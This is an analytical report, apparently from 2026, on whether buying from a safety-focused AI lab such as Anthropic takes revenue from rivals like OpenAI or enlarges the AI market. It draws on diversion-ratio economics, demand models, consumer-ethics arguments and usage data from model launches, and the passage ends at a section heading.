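# Whether buying from a safety-focused AI lab takes sales from its rivals or enlarges the AI market

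## The question and the two opposing answers

Anthropic sells individuals a subscription to its Claude AI models for about $20 a month. Some subscribers worry that advanced AI could end in catastrophe but want the tool anyway, and they choose Claude because they judge Anthropic to be more careful about safety than its competitors, above all OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. These subscribers explain the effect of their purchase in two ways. One is that they would otherwise have paid OpenAI or another less careful company, so the purchase takes $20 from that company. The other is that they would otherwise have paid nobody, so the purchase adds $20 to an industry whose growth worries them.

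In this report, a *frontier lab* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. The *careful lab* is the frontier lab that a given buyer judges to take the most care over safety. Most people who raise the question mean Anthropic, but someone who ranked the companies differently could ask it about another one. *Diversion* is the part of a purchase that the buyer would otherwise have spent with rival frontier labs. *Market expansion* is the part that adds to total spending on frontier labs.

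### How frontier labs earn money, and what it buys

The simplest product is an app with a fixed monthly fee, such as Claude's Pro and Max plans. Software developers more often use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send work to a model. They pay by the *token*, a small unit of text, code or image that the model reads or writes. According to OpenAI's *How can I stop my API subscription?*, a developer who cancels pays only for the usage already run up that month. Large organisations sign contracts that cover many employees or large volumes of tokens.

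Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage-based charges, not from people paying $20 a month for a subscription. In a prospectus filed in October 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public, the company said it expected usage-based charges to remain the "substantial majority" of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Total revenue for those months was $33.24 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so those five customers paid roughly as much as 46 million $20 subscribers would have. An answer that is right for a person choosing a chatbot could therefore easily be wrong for the usage-based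 purchases that bring in most of the revenue.

Much of the revenue goes on the chips, data centres and electricity that a lab needs to train models and run them for customers. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. The company has to book much of its capacity years before it knows how much customers will use. Revenue for July to September was $16.96 billion, which gives a *run rate* (recent revenue projected over a full year) of about $68 billion. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's committed purchases and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, which is about 13 years of sales at that rate. Those plans only make sense if revenue keeps growing a great deal.

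Investors have supplied most of Anthropic's money so far. The company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, before its shares began trading in November. Its revenue from the start of 2023 to September 2026 was only about $38 billion, based on adding the annual figures in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* to the total for 2026. So revenue not only helps a lab pay its bills but also helps persuade investors to put in much larger sums, since it is evidence that customers will pay for the product. Competitors may benefit too. *Investor spillover* is the rise in rivals' funding or valuation that follows when investors see one lab's sales and conclude that demand for AI is larger than they had thought.

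### The case for diversion

Someone who uses an AI assistant to draft letters or write code can get roughly the same service from several companies and may well have the budget for only one. If so, buying from one lab takes a sale from another.

In May 2024, several safety researchers had just left OpenAI, and the company had dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. adekcz (2024) announced in *Cancelling GPT subscription*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, that they would stop paying for ChatGPT. The post urged readers to do the same and to give up the free version as well, because their data might be worth more to OpenAI than their money. One commenter reported having subscribed to Claude. They considered Claude Opus, the strongest Claude model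 at the time, about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4, and found Anthropic much easier to trust. When someone moves a $20 subscription from OpenAI to Anthropic for those reasons, diversion looks complete, because OpenAI loses exactly what Anthropic gains.

There is weak evidence of the same behaviour among business customers. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, after more than doubling in the previous quarter. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, attributes the slowdown partly to users disliking Anthropic's models at a time when OpenAI's newest one impressed them, though he also mentions claims that usage dips in the third quarter anyway (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). If he is right about the models, many customers compare the labs and send their next piece of work to whichever is ahead. However, total revenue is not enough to identify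 which customers switched or which labs they left.

Anthropic's own case for selling as much as it can is related to this argument but distinct from it. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants its models to have, commercial success serves this purpose by letting the company do research on frontier models and giving it more influence over broader industry trends. The case rests on Anthropic's view that, if powerful AI is coming "regardless", it is better to have companies that put safety first among the leaders than to "cede that ground"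 to ones that care about it less.

Someone who says powerful AI is coming "regardless" has already assumed that one more sale barely changes how fast the industry moves, so a buyer can influence only which companies lead. Talk of ceding ground fits that assumption, since it implies that another developer will take whatever ground one gives up. But the parts of the argument about research and influence don't depend on taking sales from rivals. They would hold equally well if every dollar Anthropic earned were new to the industry. A buyer can therefore accept everything Anthropic says about its mission and still not know whether spending $20 with it reduces OpenAI's revenue.

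Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the same reasons when the shares began trading. He said that a stronger financial position "strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. According to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, he also described the goal as making the industry better whether or not Anthropic is winning at any given moment. A more skeptical column, Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), counted 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in the prospectus and noted Anthropic's warning that it cannot assure investors of achieving that purpose.

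### The case for expansion

adekcz gave a simple reason for leaving OpenAI: sending money to a company that is trying to achieve something one fears is a bad idea. Nothing in that reason is specific to OpenAI. Anthropic also trains frontier models and also spends most of its money on chips and computing, so a buyer who applies the principle consistently pays neither company, unless paying one of them keeps money from the other.

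Amodei shares the worry about speed. In September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down, and Moran quotes him as believing that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. Anthropic has warned investors that its growing use of AI in its own research may push its models' capabilities ahead of its safety work, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan built on this kind of AI-driven research and concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. If he is right, new money at the careful lab still buys faster progress.

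How often the money is new depends partly on the buyer's *outside option*, meaning what the buyer would do if it bought from no frontier lab. It might use a free tier, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), or no AI. A person whose realistic alternative to Claude Pro was the free version of Claude diverts nothing from OpenAI by upgrading. Nor does a person who adds a second subscription and keeps the first. Paying for or using more than one provider at the same time is called *multi-homing*. One participant in the discussion under adekcz's post was paying OpenAI and Anthropic $20 a month each. That person was also considering dropping to OpenAI's free tier while keeping the paid Claude plan, which would have reduced OpenAI's revenue by $20 a month without increasing Anthropic's.

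Even the person who left ChatGPT for Claude is a less clear case than it first appears, because cancelling one subscription and starting another on the same day can be separate choices with different effects. Suppose this person had decided to stop paying OpenAI whatever happened. The alternative to Claude was then a free tool, or a product from one of the smaller companies that build on open-weight models, which the same participant also recommended. OpenAI loses $20 because of the cancellation, but subscribing to Claude gives a frontier lab $20 that no frontier lab would otherwise have received.

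Anthropic's rapid growth is consistent with both creating demand and competing for customers who would have bought AI anyway, though people who favour the expansion story could also cite it. The company earned $41 million in all of 2023 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. According to the Indian Express's explanation of another figure in the prospectus, customers who together spent $100 a year earlier were now spending about $900. These figures show growth over time, whereas market expansion, as defined above, compares a purchase with what the same buyer would otherwise have done. Suppose a company buys AI for the first time this year, was always going to, and chooses Claude over ChatGPT at the last moment. Industry revenue is higher than last year's, yet the purchase is pure diversion, because without Claude the money would have gone to OpenAI.

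### Why the answer is a proportion

Most real purchases partly take sales from rivals and partly enlarge the market. For example, a firm that pays OpenAI $1,000 a month for tokens might start sending its harder jobs to Claude for $600 a month, reducing its OpenAI bill to $700. Of the $600 Anthropic receives, $300 would otherwise have gone to OpenAI and $300 is new spending. The *diversion ratio*, the fraction of the purchase taken from rivals, is therefore 0.5, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

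A group's spending can also be part diversion and part expansion, even when each member's is entirely one or the other. Suppose ten people take out a $20 Claude subscription on a friend's advice. If four of them drop ChatGPT to do so and the other six would never have paid for AI, then $80 of the $200 is diversion and $120 is expansion. The friend's advice has a diversion ratio of 0.4, although each subscriber's is either 0 or 1. Someone who doesn't know which kind of buyer they are similarly has to work with a probability.

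One reply is that $20 is too little to matter, and a participant in the 2024 discussion said roughly the same about ChatGPT. That may be a reason not to worry about the purchase, but it doesn't help decide between the two answers, because a smaller purchase reduces both the sales taken from rivals and the amount added to the market, without changing the ratio between them.

The diversion ratio a buyer should want depends on how they judge each lab's *risk weight*, the expected harm from one extra dollar of revenue there relative to other labs. Someone who thinks a dollar at Anthropic is only slightly less harmful than a dollar at OpenAI should expect buying from Anthropic to do good on balance only if nearly all of the money would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. Someone who thinks the extra dollar at Anthropic is harmless should expect the purchase to do good even if it diverts only a little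 money from OpenAI. Whether the careful lab is safer is a separate question from where the money would otherwise have gone.

An estimate of the ratio starts with what the buyer would otherwise have done, which the buyer knows better than any dataset can show. The buyer can then check that guess against market evidence, such as how spending changed when labs released new models, and whether payment records show customers switching labs, adding another or buying for the first time. Other people's responses can change this first estimate. A lab short of computing power may have to turn one customer away, or raise prices, to serve another. Part of the payment can also reach competitors directly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and, along with Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it.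 Investors may revise what they expect of every lab, and a rival that loses sales may slow down or race harder. Finally, the buyer adds up how much money each lab has gained or lost and applies the risk weights.

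## Working out what the buyer would otherwise have done

Suppose a buyer spends *s* dollars with the careful lab, and a fraction *D* of that money, called the diversion ratio, would otherwise have gone to rival frontier labs. Rivals lose *D* × *s*, and total frontier-lab revenue grows by the rest, (1 − *D*) × *s*. If *s* is $20 and *D* is 0.4, rivals lose $8 and total revenue grows by $12. Estimating *D* is the hard part, and it means working out what the buyer would otherwise have done.

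Only extra spending at the safety-focused lab counts towards *s*. Someone who moves from a $20 Claude plan to a $100 one spends an extra $80, and only that $80 needs to be divided between diversion and expansion.

### Four kinds of buyer

The table applies the formula to four buyers who choose Claude. The amounts are invented and cover one month.

| Buyer | Extra paid to the careful lab | Lost by rivals | *D* | Growth in total frontier revenue |
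|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops ChatGPT for Claude | $20 | $20 | 1 | $0 |
| Keeps ChatGPT and adds Claude | $20 | $0 | 0 | $20 |
| Buys AI for the first time, and was equally likely to choose ChatGPT or nothing | $20 | $10 on average | 0.5 | $10 |
| Has a fixed AI budget, and moves $700 from rival labs and $300 from an open-weight service | $1,000 | $700 | 0.7 | $300 |

The first row assumes equal prices. Someone who drops a $200 ChatGPT plan for a $20 Claude plan costs OpenAI ten times what Anthropic gains, so *D* is 10 and total frontier revenue falls by $180. *D* normally lies between 0 and 1, but the formula also works for values outside that range.

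Adding a second vendor gives a ratio of 0 only if the first vendor earns as much as it would have without the second. This is easy to check when the firm pays flat monthly fees. It is harder when the firm pays by the token, because the firm can divert money from OpenAI without its OpenAI bill falling. If the bill would have risen from $1,000 to $1,300 as the firm used more AI, but stays at $1,000 because the extra work goes to Claude, OpenAI has lost $300.

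First-time buyers are the hardest to classify because they have no cancelled subscription to use as evidence. Their ratio depends on how close they already were to paying for some AI product. It is near 1 for someone who had been comparing Claude with ChatGPT, and near 0 for someone who signed up on impulse after a friend's demonstration.

Whether a fixed budget leads to complete diversion depends on what else it covers. If it covers all software, the money for Claude might otherwise have gone to a design program or an accounting package, and then the whole purchase is new money for frontier labs. A manager who finds Claude useful this year may also ask for a larger AI budget next year.

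A buyer who knows what it would otherwise have done should base its estimate on that, not on what other customers do. If a firm had a contract from OpenAI ready to sign when it chose Claude, its ratio is close to 1 even if most Claude customers had never paid for AI before. Someone who writes a post urging thousands of readers to choose Claude can't ask each of them what they would otherwise have done, so the writer needs an average ratio.

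That average should weight each buyer by the amount they spend. Suppose 99 readers each spend $20 on Claude that they would otherwise have kept, and one firm moves $10,000 from OpenAI to Claude. The firm is 1% of the buyers, but about 83% of the money is diversion. The average should also leave out anyone who would have bought Claude without reading the post.

### How a first purchase affects later ones

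A first subscription may start a habit, and the later spending can go to any lab. Someone who would never otherwise have paid for AI might use Claude for six months at $20 a month, get used to having an assistant, and then pay for ChatGPT at the same price for the next eighteen months. Anthropic gains $120 and OpenAI gains $360, so the ratio over two years is −3, and the $120 purchase has added $480 to frontier labs' revenue.

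A second person might have planned to start paying for ChatGPT in six months, but instead starts paying for Claude today and stays for two years. The first $120 is new to the industry, but the other $360 would have gone to OpenAI, so the ratio over two years is 0.75. In the first month, both people's spending looks entirely new to the industry.

Which case is more typical depends on how loyal customers are to the lab they try first. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found mixed evidence of loyalty on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. Demand for Claude stayed strong in early 2025 even though a Google model was cheaper and scored higher on a coding benchmark, but popular apps also used a mix of models from different companies. This evidence is old for this market and leaves out people who use the labs' own apps, so it is a weak guide to what a new $20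 subscriber will do two years later. It does suggest that it would be a mistake to assume customers stay permanently loyal to their first lab.

### The diversion ratio in the economics of competition

Economists who study mergers approach the same ratio from the other direction, by asking where customers go when they leave. Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, define the diversion ratio from product *j* to product *k* as the fraction of customers leaving *j* after a price rise who switch to *k*. For a small rise in *j*'s price, it is the increase in *k*'s sales divided by the decrease in *j*'s:

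*D*(*j* → *k*) = (∂*q*ₖ/∂*p*ⱼ) ÷ (−∂*q*ⱼ/∂*p*ⱼ)

where *q* is the quantity sold and *p* the price. If a price rise costs Claude 100 customers and 40 of them take up ChatGPT, the ratio from Claude to ChatGPT is 0.4. Adding the ratios for all the rival frontier labs gives *D*. Antitrust authorities care about the figure because a company that raises one product's price loses less if many of the departing customers move to another product it owns, so a merger between close competitors makes price rises more tempting.

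Few customers leave over a small price rise, so it is hard to find enough of them to question. According to Conlon and Mortimer, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority therefore asks shoppers where they would go if a store closed. A Claude subscriber can similarly ask themselves what they would pay for next month if Anthropic shut down tomorrow.

Merger studies often measure diversion in customers, whereas the accounting above measures it in dollars. If 40 of 100 departing customers choose a plan that costs half as much, diversion is 0.4 in customers but 0.2 in revenue. *Merger Analysis with Unobserved Prices* (2024) uses revenue diversion, which is the measure a buyer needs here.

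The distinction between taking sales and creating them also appears in the theory of how many firms a market should have. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, compare what a new firm gains by entering a market with what society gains. They describe a *business-stealing effect*, which exists when existing firms sell less because the new one has entered. In a market where every firm sells the same thing, the gain to society from one more firm is

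the entrant's profit + *N* × (*P* − *c*′) × (d*q*/d*N*)

where *N* is the number of firms, *P* the price, *c*′ the cost of producing one more unit, and d*q*/d*N* the change in each firm's output when another enters. With business stealing, d*q*/d*N* is negative, so the entrant's profit overstates its value to society. Too many firms then enter, and each pays set-up costs to fight over sales that others would have made. In one of their examples, seven firms enter a market that would be best served by three. Variety works in the other direction, since a new firm with a different product benefits customers in ways that it can't fully charge for.

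Mankiw and Whinston treat the sales a new firm takes from existing firms as wasteful, and the output it adds to the market as useful. A buyer who wants less money to reach the less careful AI labs takes the opposite view, seeing sales taken from those labs as the benefit and growth in the market as the drawback.

Their theory also suggests how to measure the effect for a whole market. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* uses data from 135 US metropolitan areas to estimate how listening and revenue vary with the number of stations. If total listening hardly rises when there are more stations, most of a new station's audience comes from existing stations.

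### Estimating the average from market shares

An advocate who has only market shares can roughly estimate what buyers would otherwise have done with the *logit model*, a standard model of how people choose between options. It gives each option a value, *V*, that is the same for everyone, and adds a random element for each person's taste. The share choosing option *j* is then *e*^*V*ⱼ divided by the sum of *e*^*V* over all the options.

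Removing *j* takes its term out of that sum and leaves the other terms alone. Every remaining share therefore grows in the same proportion, from *s*ₖ to *s*ₖ/(1 − *s*ⱼ). Option *k* gains *s*ₖ/(1 − *s*ⱼ) − *s*ₖ, which equals *s*ⱼ × *s*ₖ/(1 − *s*ⱼ). Dividing by the *s*ⱼ that option *j* lost gives

*D*(*j* → *k*) = *s*ₖ ÷ (1 − *s*ⱼ)

A small price rise gives the same answer. *Merger Analysis with Unobserved Prices* derives the same formula for revenue, using shares of spending instead of shares of customers, under a different model with a representative consumer.

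Suppose the careful lab has 10% of the market, two rivals have 30% and 10%, and the other 50% choose the outside option. Under the model, 30/90 (33%) of customers who leave the careful lab go to the larger rival, 10/90 (11%) go to the smaller one, and 50/90 (56%) choose the outside option. *D* is therefore 0.44, so a $20 subscription takes about $9 from rivals and adds about $11 to the industry.

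The answer depends heavily on who counts as being in the market. If the outside option were 80% and the three labs kept their relative sizes, *D* would fall to 0.17. If it were 20%, *D* would be 0.76. From the same sales, an analyst will find mostly expansion if every adult with a phone counts as a potential customer, and mostly diversion if only people already shopping for an AI subscription do. In simulated data on breakfast cereal, Conlon and Mortimer found that tripling the assumed size of the outside option raised estimated diversion to it from about 33% to 78%. Sales records don't count the people who chose a free tool or nothing, and *Demand estimation without outside good shares* (2026) addresses how to estimate demand when the size of that group is unknown.

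Logit also assumes that customers who leave a product divide among the other options strictly in proportion to those options' market shares. Real products are closer to some competitors than to others. *Diversion and the Use of Second-Choice Data* (Mortimer 2022) illustrates this with an example in which Verizon has more customers than AT&T, yet 45% of people leaving T-Mobile go to AT&T and only 30% to Verizon. Similarly, the main alternative for a programmer who uses Claude might be a small lab with a good coding model, even if a larger lab has far more casual users.

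The most important error for this question is misjudging how many buyers would otherwise pay for no AI. Someone who pays for Claude has already shown more interest in AI than a typical member of the public, so is probably more likely to pay another lab if Claude disappears. Conlon and Mortimer's work on US car sales shows how much such differences between people can matter. In their preferred model, about 20% of customers who leave a car after a price change buy no new car. When Conlon and Mortimer removed the differences in how sensitive buyers are to price, the estimate rose to around 89%.

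A *nested logit* model deals with part of the problem by putting similar options into groups, or nests, and letting customers prefer to stay within their group. A number between 0 and 1 sets the strength of that preference, with 0 giving plain logit. If the three labs share a nest and the number is 0.5, the split in the example above becomes 53% to the larger rival, 18% to the smaller one and 29% to the outside option. *D* rises from 0.44 to 0.71 with no change in market shares. At 0.78, the value Conlon and Mortimer estimated for cars, *D* would be 0.87, though there is no reason to expect AI customers to behave like car buyers. The example shows that market shares alone aren't enough to tell whether most of the money is diverted.

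The two authors found that this simple nested model estimated diversion to the outside option fairly well but understated diversion to each product's closest competitors. That weakness hardly matters to a buyer who regards all rival labs as equally risky, but it matters more to one who assigns them different risk weights.

A richer model can give an answer that plain logit rules out. *Demand Estimation for Rationally Inattentive Consumers* (2026) applies two models to the same data on tuna products. In plain logit, when a product's price rises, 94% of the share it loses goes to the outside option. In the richer model the figure is 139%, so the other tuna products in the study lose customers too. The equivalent for AI would be a negative *D*, with purchases from one lab increasing sales at the others, as with the person whose Claude habit led to a ChatGPT subscription.

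### Asking customers about their second choice

Surveys of second choices reduce the need to guess how close the products are. *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (Compiani, Morozov and Seiler, 2025) tested how well models could predict second choices. Participants chose one book from a list of ten, then chose again from the remaining nine. The researchers fitted their models only to the first choices. A model that allowed people to value book attributes differently predicted the second choices better than plain logit did. Replacing those attributes with the text of customer reviews improved the predictions by about as much again.

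Even an accurate survey of second choices may describe the wrong customers. In Conlon and Mortimer's model of the car market, about 20% of the buyers a car loses after a small price rise buy no new car, compared with about 15% when the car is withdrawn from sale. Each person's alternatives are the same in both cases, but a small price rise mostly drives away price-sensitive buyers, who are also more likely to go without a new car.

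An appeal to choose the careful lab would persuade yet another group, people who take AI risk seriously. Some of them might be unusually willing to go without paid AI, which would make their *D* lower than the average Claude customer's. Others may need AI for work and be choosing only between labs. An advocate would learn more by asking people who responded to the appeal what they would otherwise have bought than by surveying Claude's customers in general.

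### Whether one purchase can matter at all

A person who cancels ChatGPT leaves OpenAI with $20 less in revenue. That may be too little to affect any lab's decisions about how many chips to buy or how large a model to train.

Philosophers have debated the same objection in the ethics of consumption, often using the example of buying chicken. Kagan (2011) imagines a butcher who orders another 25 chickens each time 25 have sold. Only one purchase in every 25 triggers an order, and the rest have no effect. A customer who doesn't know which kind of purchase theirs is has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to be raised, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more is raised, the same as if the butcher replaced each bird individually.

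The same reasoning applies to a lab that orders another $100 million of computing whenever its annual revenue grows by $100 million. A subscription worth $240 a year has about a 1 in 417,000 chance of triggering an order. Multiplying that chance by $100 million gives an average of $240 of computing per subscription.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that the chance is often much smaller than this calculation assumes. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. A customer who knows this has almost no chance of making the purchase that takes sales past 18,000, so the expected effect of one purchase on production is close to zero shirts rather than one. Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar buffers. Shops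 throw away unsold meat, and ranchers decide how many cattle to raise mainly based on their land, feed and money, not tiny changes in price.

Kagan's 1 in 25 chance applies, in his words, "absent any special information to the contrary". Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often buyers have such information. Budolfson believes we usually know enough about supply chains to say that one purchase is probably nowhere near a threshold. He also points out that a small chance of a large effect equals the average effect only if the large effect grows in proportion as the chance shrinks.

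*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a philosophy blog post, replies by asking how many more people would have to change their behaviour to get past the buffers. If even a large group could not do it, the group has no more reason to act than the individual has, and what is best for one person does not conflict with what is best for everyone. An advocate therefore can't call each reader's AI purchase pointless while expecting the same purchases to matter together. A companion post, *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), responds to the philosopher Julia Nefsky, who doubts that expected value can justify individual action when a person has only a tiny chance of making a difference, or would make only a tiny difference.

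AI labs differ from Richard's business in ways that help Kagan's argument. Richard's sales stay within a narrow range that his customer knows, whereas Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in one quarter and outsiders don't know what sales figures would lead it to order more computing. A company growing that fast keeps crossing thresholds, so an extra sale mostly makes the next order come slightly sooner. Any money a lab doesn't spend this month is also still available the next, whereas unsold chicken spoils.

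Budolfson's point about ranchers does apply to AI labs, though. Labs commit to computing years ahead, based on forecasts and with a great deal of investors' money, so actual sales may only loosely affect what they order. The average effect is a reasonable starting point for a buyer, but the true effect per dollar could be well below it and could differ between labs. If OpenAI's plans depend less on its current sales than Anthropic's do, then moving $20 from OpenAI to Anthropic slows OpenAI by less than it speeds up Anthropic, even though OpenAI loses the full $20 that Anthropic gains.

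## What model launches show about new demand

When a lab releases a new model, many customers decide within a few weeks whether to use it. Researchers can compare the use of other models before and after the launch to try to infer what those customers would otherwise have chosen. If customers move existing work to the new model, use of the others should fall. If they mostly use it for new work, use of the others should hold steady while total use rises.

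This would be simple if the market stood still between launches. AI use has been growing so fast that the change in total use after a launch is really

*E* − *L* + *G*

where *E* is use of the new model, *L* is the use that other models lose because of it, and *G* is the growth that would have happened without the launch. Usage data give the total and *E*, but nobody observes *L* or *G* directly. Suppose total use rises from 100 to 140 in a month and the new model accounts for all 40 of the increase. If the market would otherwise have stayed at 100, *L* is 0 and the launch created all of its own demand. If the market would have grown to 130 anyway, *L* is 30, so three-quarters of the new model's use came at the expense of other models even though none of them shrank.

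*L* is also broader than diversion, because some of the losses fall on the lab's own older models or on open-weight ones.

### Launches on a marketplace for developers

Fradkin tried this method on OpenRouter, using daily figures for 249 models from 11 January to 11 April 2025. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell as use of the new model rose. He saw no obvious change in the use of DeepSeek's model, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3.1. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, on 5 February. It was soon used more than every model he compared it with, and use of those models didn't dip. Use of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did very well on benchmarks when it appeared in late March, also grew quickly, with no visible drop in the use of other models. He interprets both Google launches as expanding the market.

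That interpretation assumes that nothing else important happened at the same time, such as a large app joining OpenRouter, and that the launch didn't bring people to OpenRouter from elsewhere. If a developer who had been buying directly from OpenAI opened an OpenRouter account to try Gemini, their purchases would look like new demand in these data, because Fradkin couldn't see the direct sales OpenAI lost.

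The bigger problem is that OpenRouter itself was growing, from about 50 billion tokens a day to over 250 billion in those three months, or roughly 70% a month. A model that would have grown by 70% but grew by 30% has lost a lot of business, even though the chart shows its usage rising.

Token use is also a poor measure of revenue. While token use rose fivefold, daily spending rose only from about $85,000 to just over $200,000, by Fradkin's estimate. Google's models cost an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, compared with $3.81 for Anthropic's, and the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that first appeared on the site was free. A launch can therefore greatly increase token use while adding little to any lab's revenue.

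Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) replaced this early study with a larger one, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, which covers all of 2025 and adds three more launches. For each launch, they plotted use of the five most popular models at the time for 20 days on either side. Claude 4 Sonnet repeated the earlier pattern, with use of Claude 3.7 falling by about as much as use of the new model rose. The longer data somewhat changed the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Use of Claude 3.7 and a DeepSeek model flattened as Gemini gained share, although there was no sudden break on the launch date. Because the platform was growing so quickly, flat use may well represent a loss for those models.

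The same researchers looked at whether total token use jumped at each launch. With one exception, it continued along its existing trend. This is some evidence against the idea that Gemini 2.0 Flash created its own demand, since the total should then have grown faster than before. The researchers suggest that any one launch had a small effect compared with overall growth. Another possibility is that most of the growth would have happened anyway and Google captured a large part of it. In that case, *G* and *L* were both large, and much of the apparent expansion was diverted from models that would otherwise have done the work.

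The study also used data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of firms using the two most popular existing models immediately fell steeply. This is the study's clearest case of substitution, but OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time, so it was probably replacing its own products, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7. A survey cited in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) found a similar pattern at large companies, where 66% of teams had upgraded to a newer model from an existing vendor in the past year and only 11% had changed vendors.

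In the 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives* version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis relied on data from OpenRouter. They emphasise in the abstract the rapid turnover among leading models and the differences between them, which make it unlikely that every sale at one lab replaces an equivalent sale at another.

### How a rival can lose share without losing sales

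The exception was Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in late August 2025. Within a week it won a huge share of usage on OpenRouter, and Google's and Anthropic's shares of usage fell substantially. But use of the other leading models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, continued on its earlier trends. Demirer and colleagues conclude that Grok enlarged the market.

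Both things can be true because a share is a fraction of a changing total. A lab that handles 40 of 100 tokens has 40% of the market. If a new model adds 25 tokens that nobody would otherwise have used, the lab still handles 40, but its share falls to 32%. That drop of eight percentage points is not evidence that the new model diverted usage from the lab.

This is the study's best evidence of expansion, because total use jumped and use of rivals' models didn't visibly fall. But it is weak evidence about paying customers. xAI subsidised the model heavily, and users of the popular coding app Roo Code got it free, so much of the extra use may have happened only because the model was free. Slower losses also wouldn't show up in the 20-day window. A firm that tried Grok in September might have moved its main coding work away from Claude in November, and Anthropic's models did stop being programmers'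 usual first choice after Grok arrived.

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of January 2025, 62% a year later, and 23% in July 2026. Their weekly volume still grew almost fortyfold over the whole period, from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.19 trillion. From January to July 2026, their volume nearly tripled, while the volume of all other models grew more than fifteenfold.

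If the four labs had kept their 62% share, they would have handled about 36 trillion tokens a week in July 2026, 23 trillion more than they did. Cheap open-weight models attract a lot of work that nobody would pay frontier prices for, so not all of the difference was lost sales. Some of it probably was, though. Taboga mentions a startup, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

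The July figures suggest that developers now have a serious outside option. Under the logit formula, diversion from one of the four labs to the other three can't exceed the four labs' combined market share, which was 0.62 in January 2026 and 0.23 in July. These ceilings are based on tokens, and ceilings based on dollars would be higher because closed models cost more. Logit's proportional split is also doubtful for people who have already chosen to pay several times as much for Claude. The ceilings also treat Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of the near-frontier model Kimi K3, as part of the outside option, though some buyers would consider it a rival frontier lab.

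### Whether customers use several labs at once

If customers commonly pay several labs, a new purchase is less likely to mean that they cancelled an old one. Fradkin found a mix of models within popular apps, but that doesn't show that individual customers use more than one. An app where half the users choose only Claude and half choose only Gemini can have the same totals for each model as one where everybody uses both.

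Demirer and colleagues tracked individual firms in the Azure data and found that the share using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still did over 90% of their work on a single model, so the researchers think the firms were mainly experimenting.

However, these figures are very weak evidence about whether firms use several labs, because the Azure sample consists mainly of OpenAI models. A firm that used GPT-4o and an older OpenAI model counts as multi-homing, while one that used GPT-4o through Azure and Claude through Amazon counts as using one model. Azure began offering Anthropic's models only after the sample ended.

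OpenRouter's own records cover many more labs. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses data on millions of anonymised accounts from January 2024 to April 2026. The average account used more than five models, and 70% of accounts used at least two providers. However, OpenRouter is designed to make using several providers easy, and Borri and colleagues warn that it probably has too many developers and sophisticated users to represent the wider market. The 70% figure also includes both people who use two providers side by side and people who left one for the other.

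Even reliable evidence of multi-homing, where customers use more than one lab, wouldn't show that new purchases mostly enlarge the market. A developer whose program connects to both OpenAI and Anthropic can send each job to either one with almost no effort, which makes it easier for one lab to take sales from the other.

### Launches and the growth of phone apps

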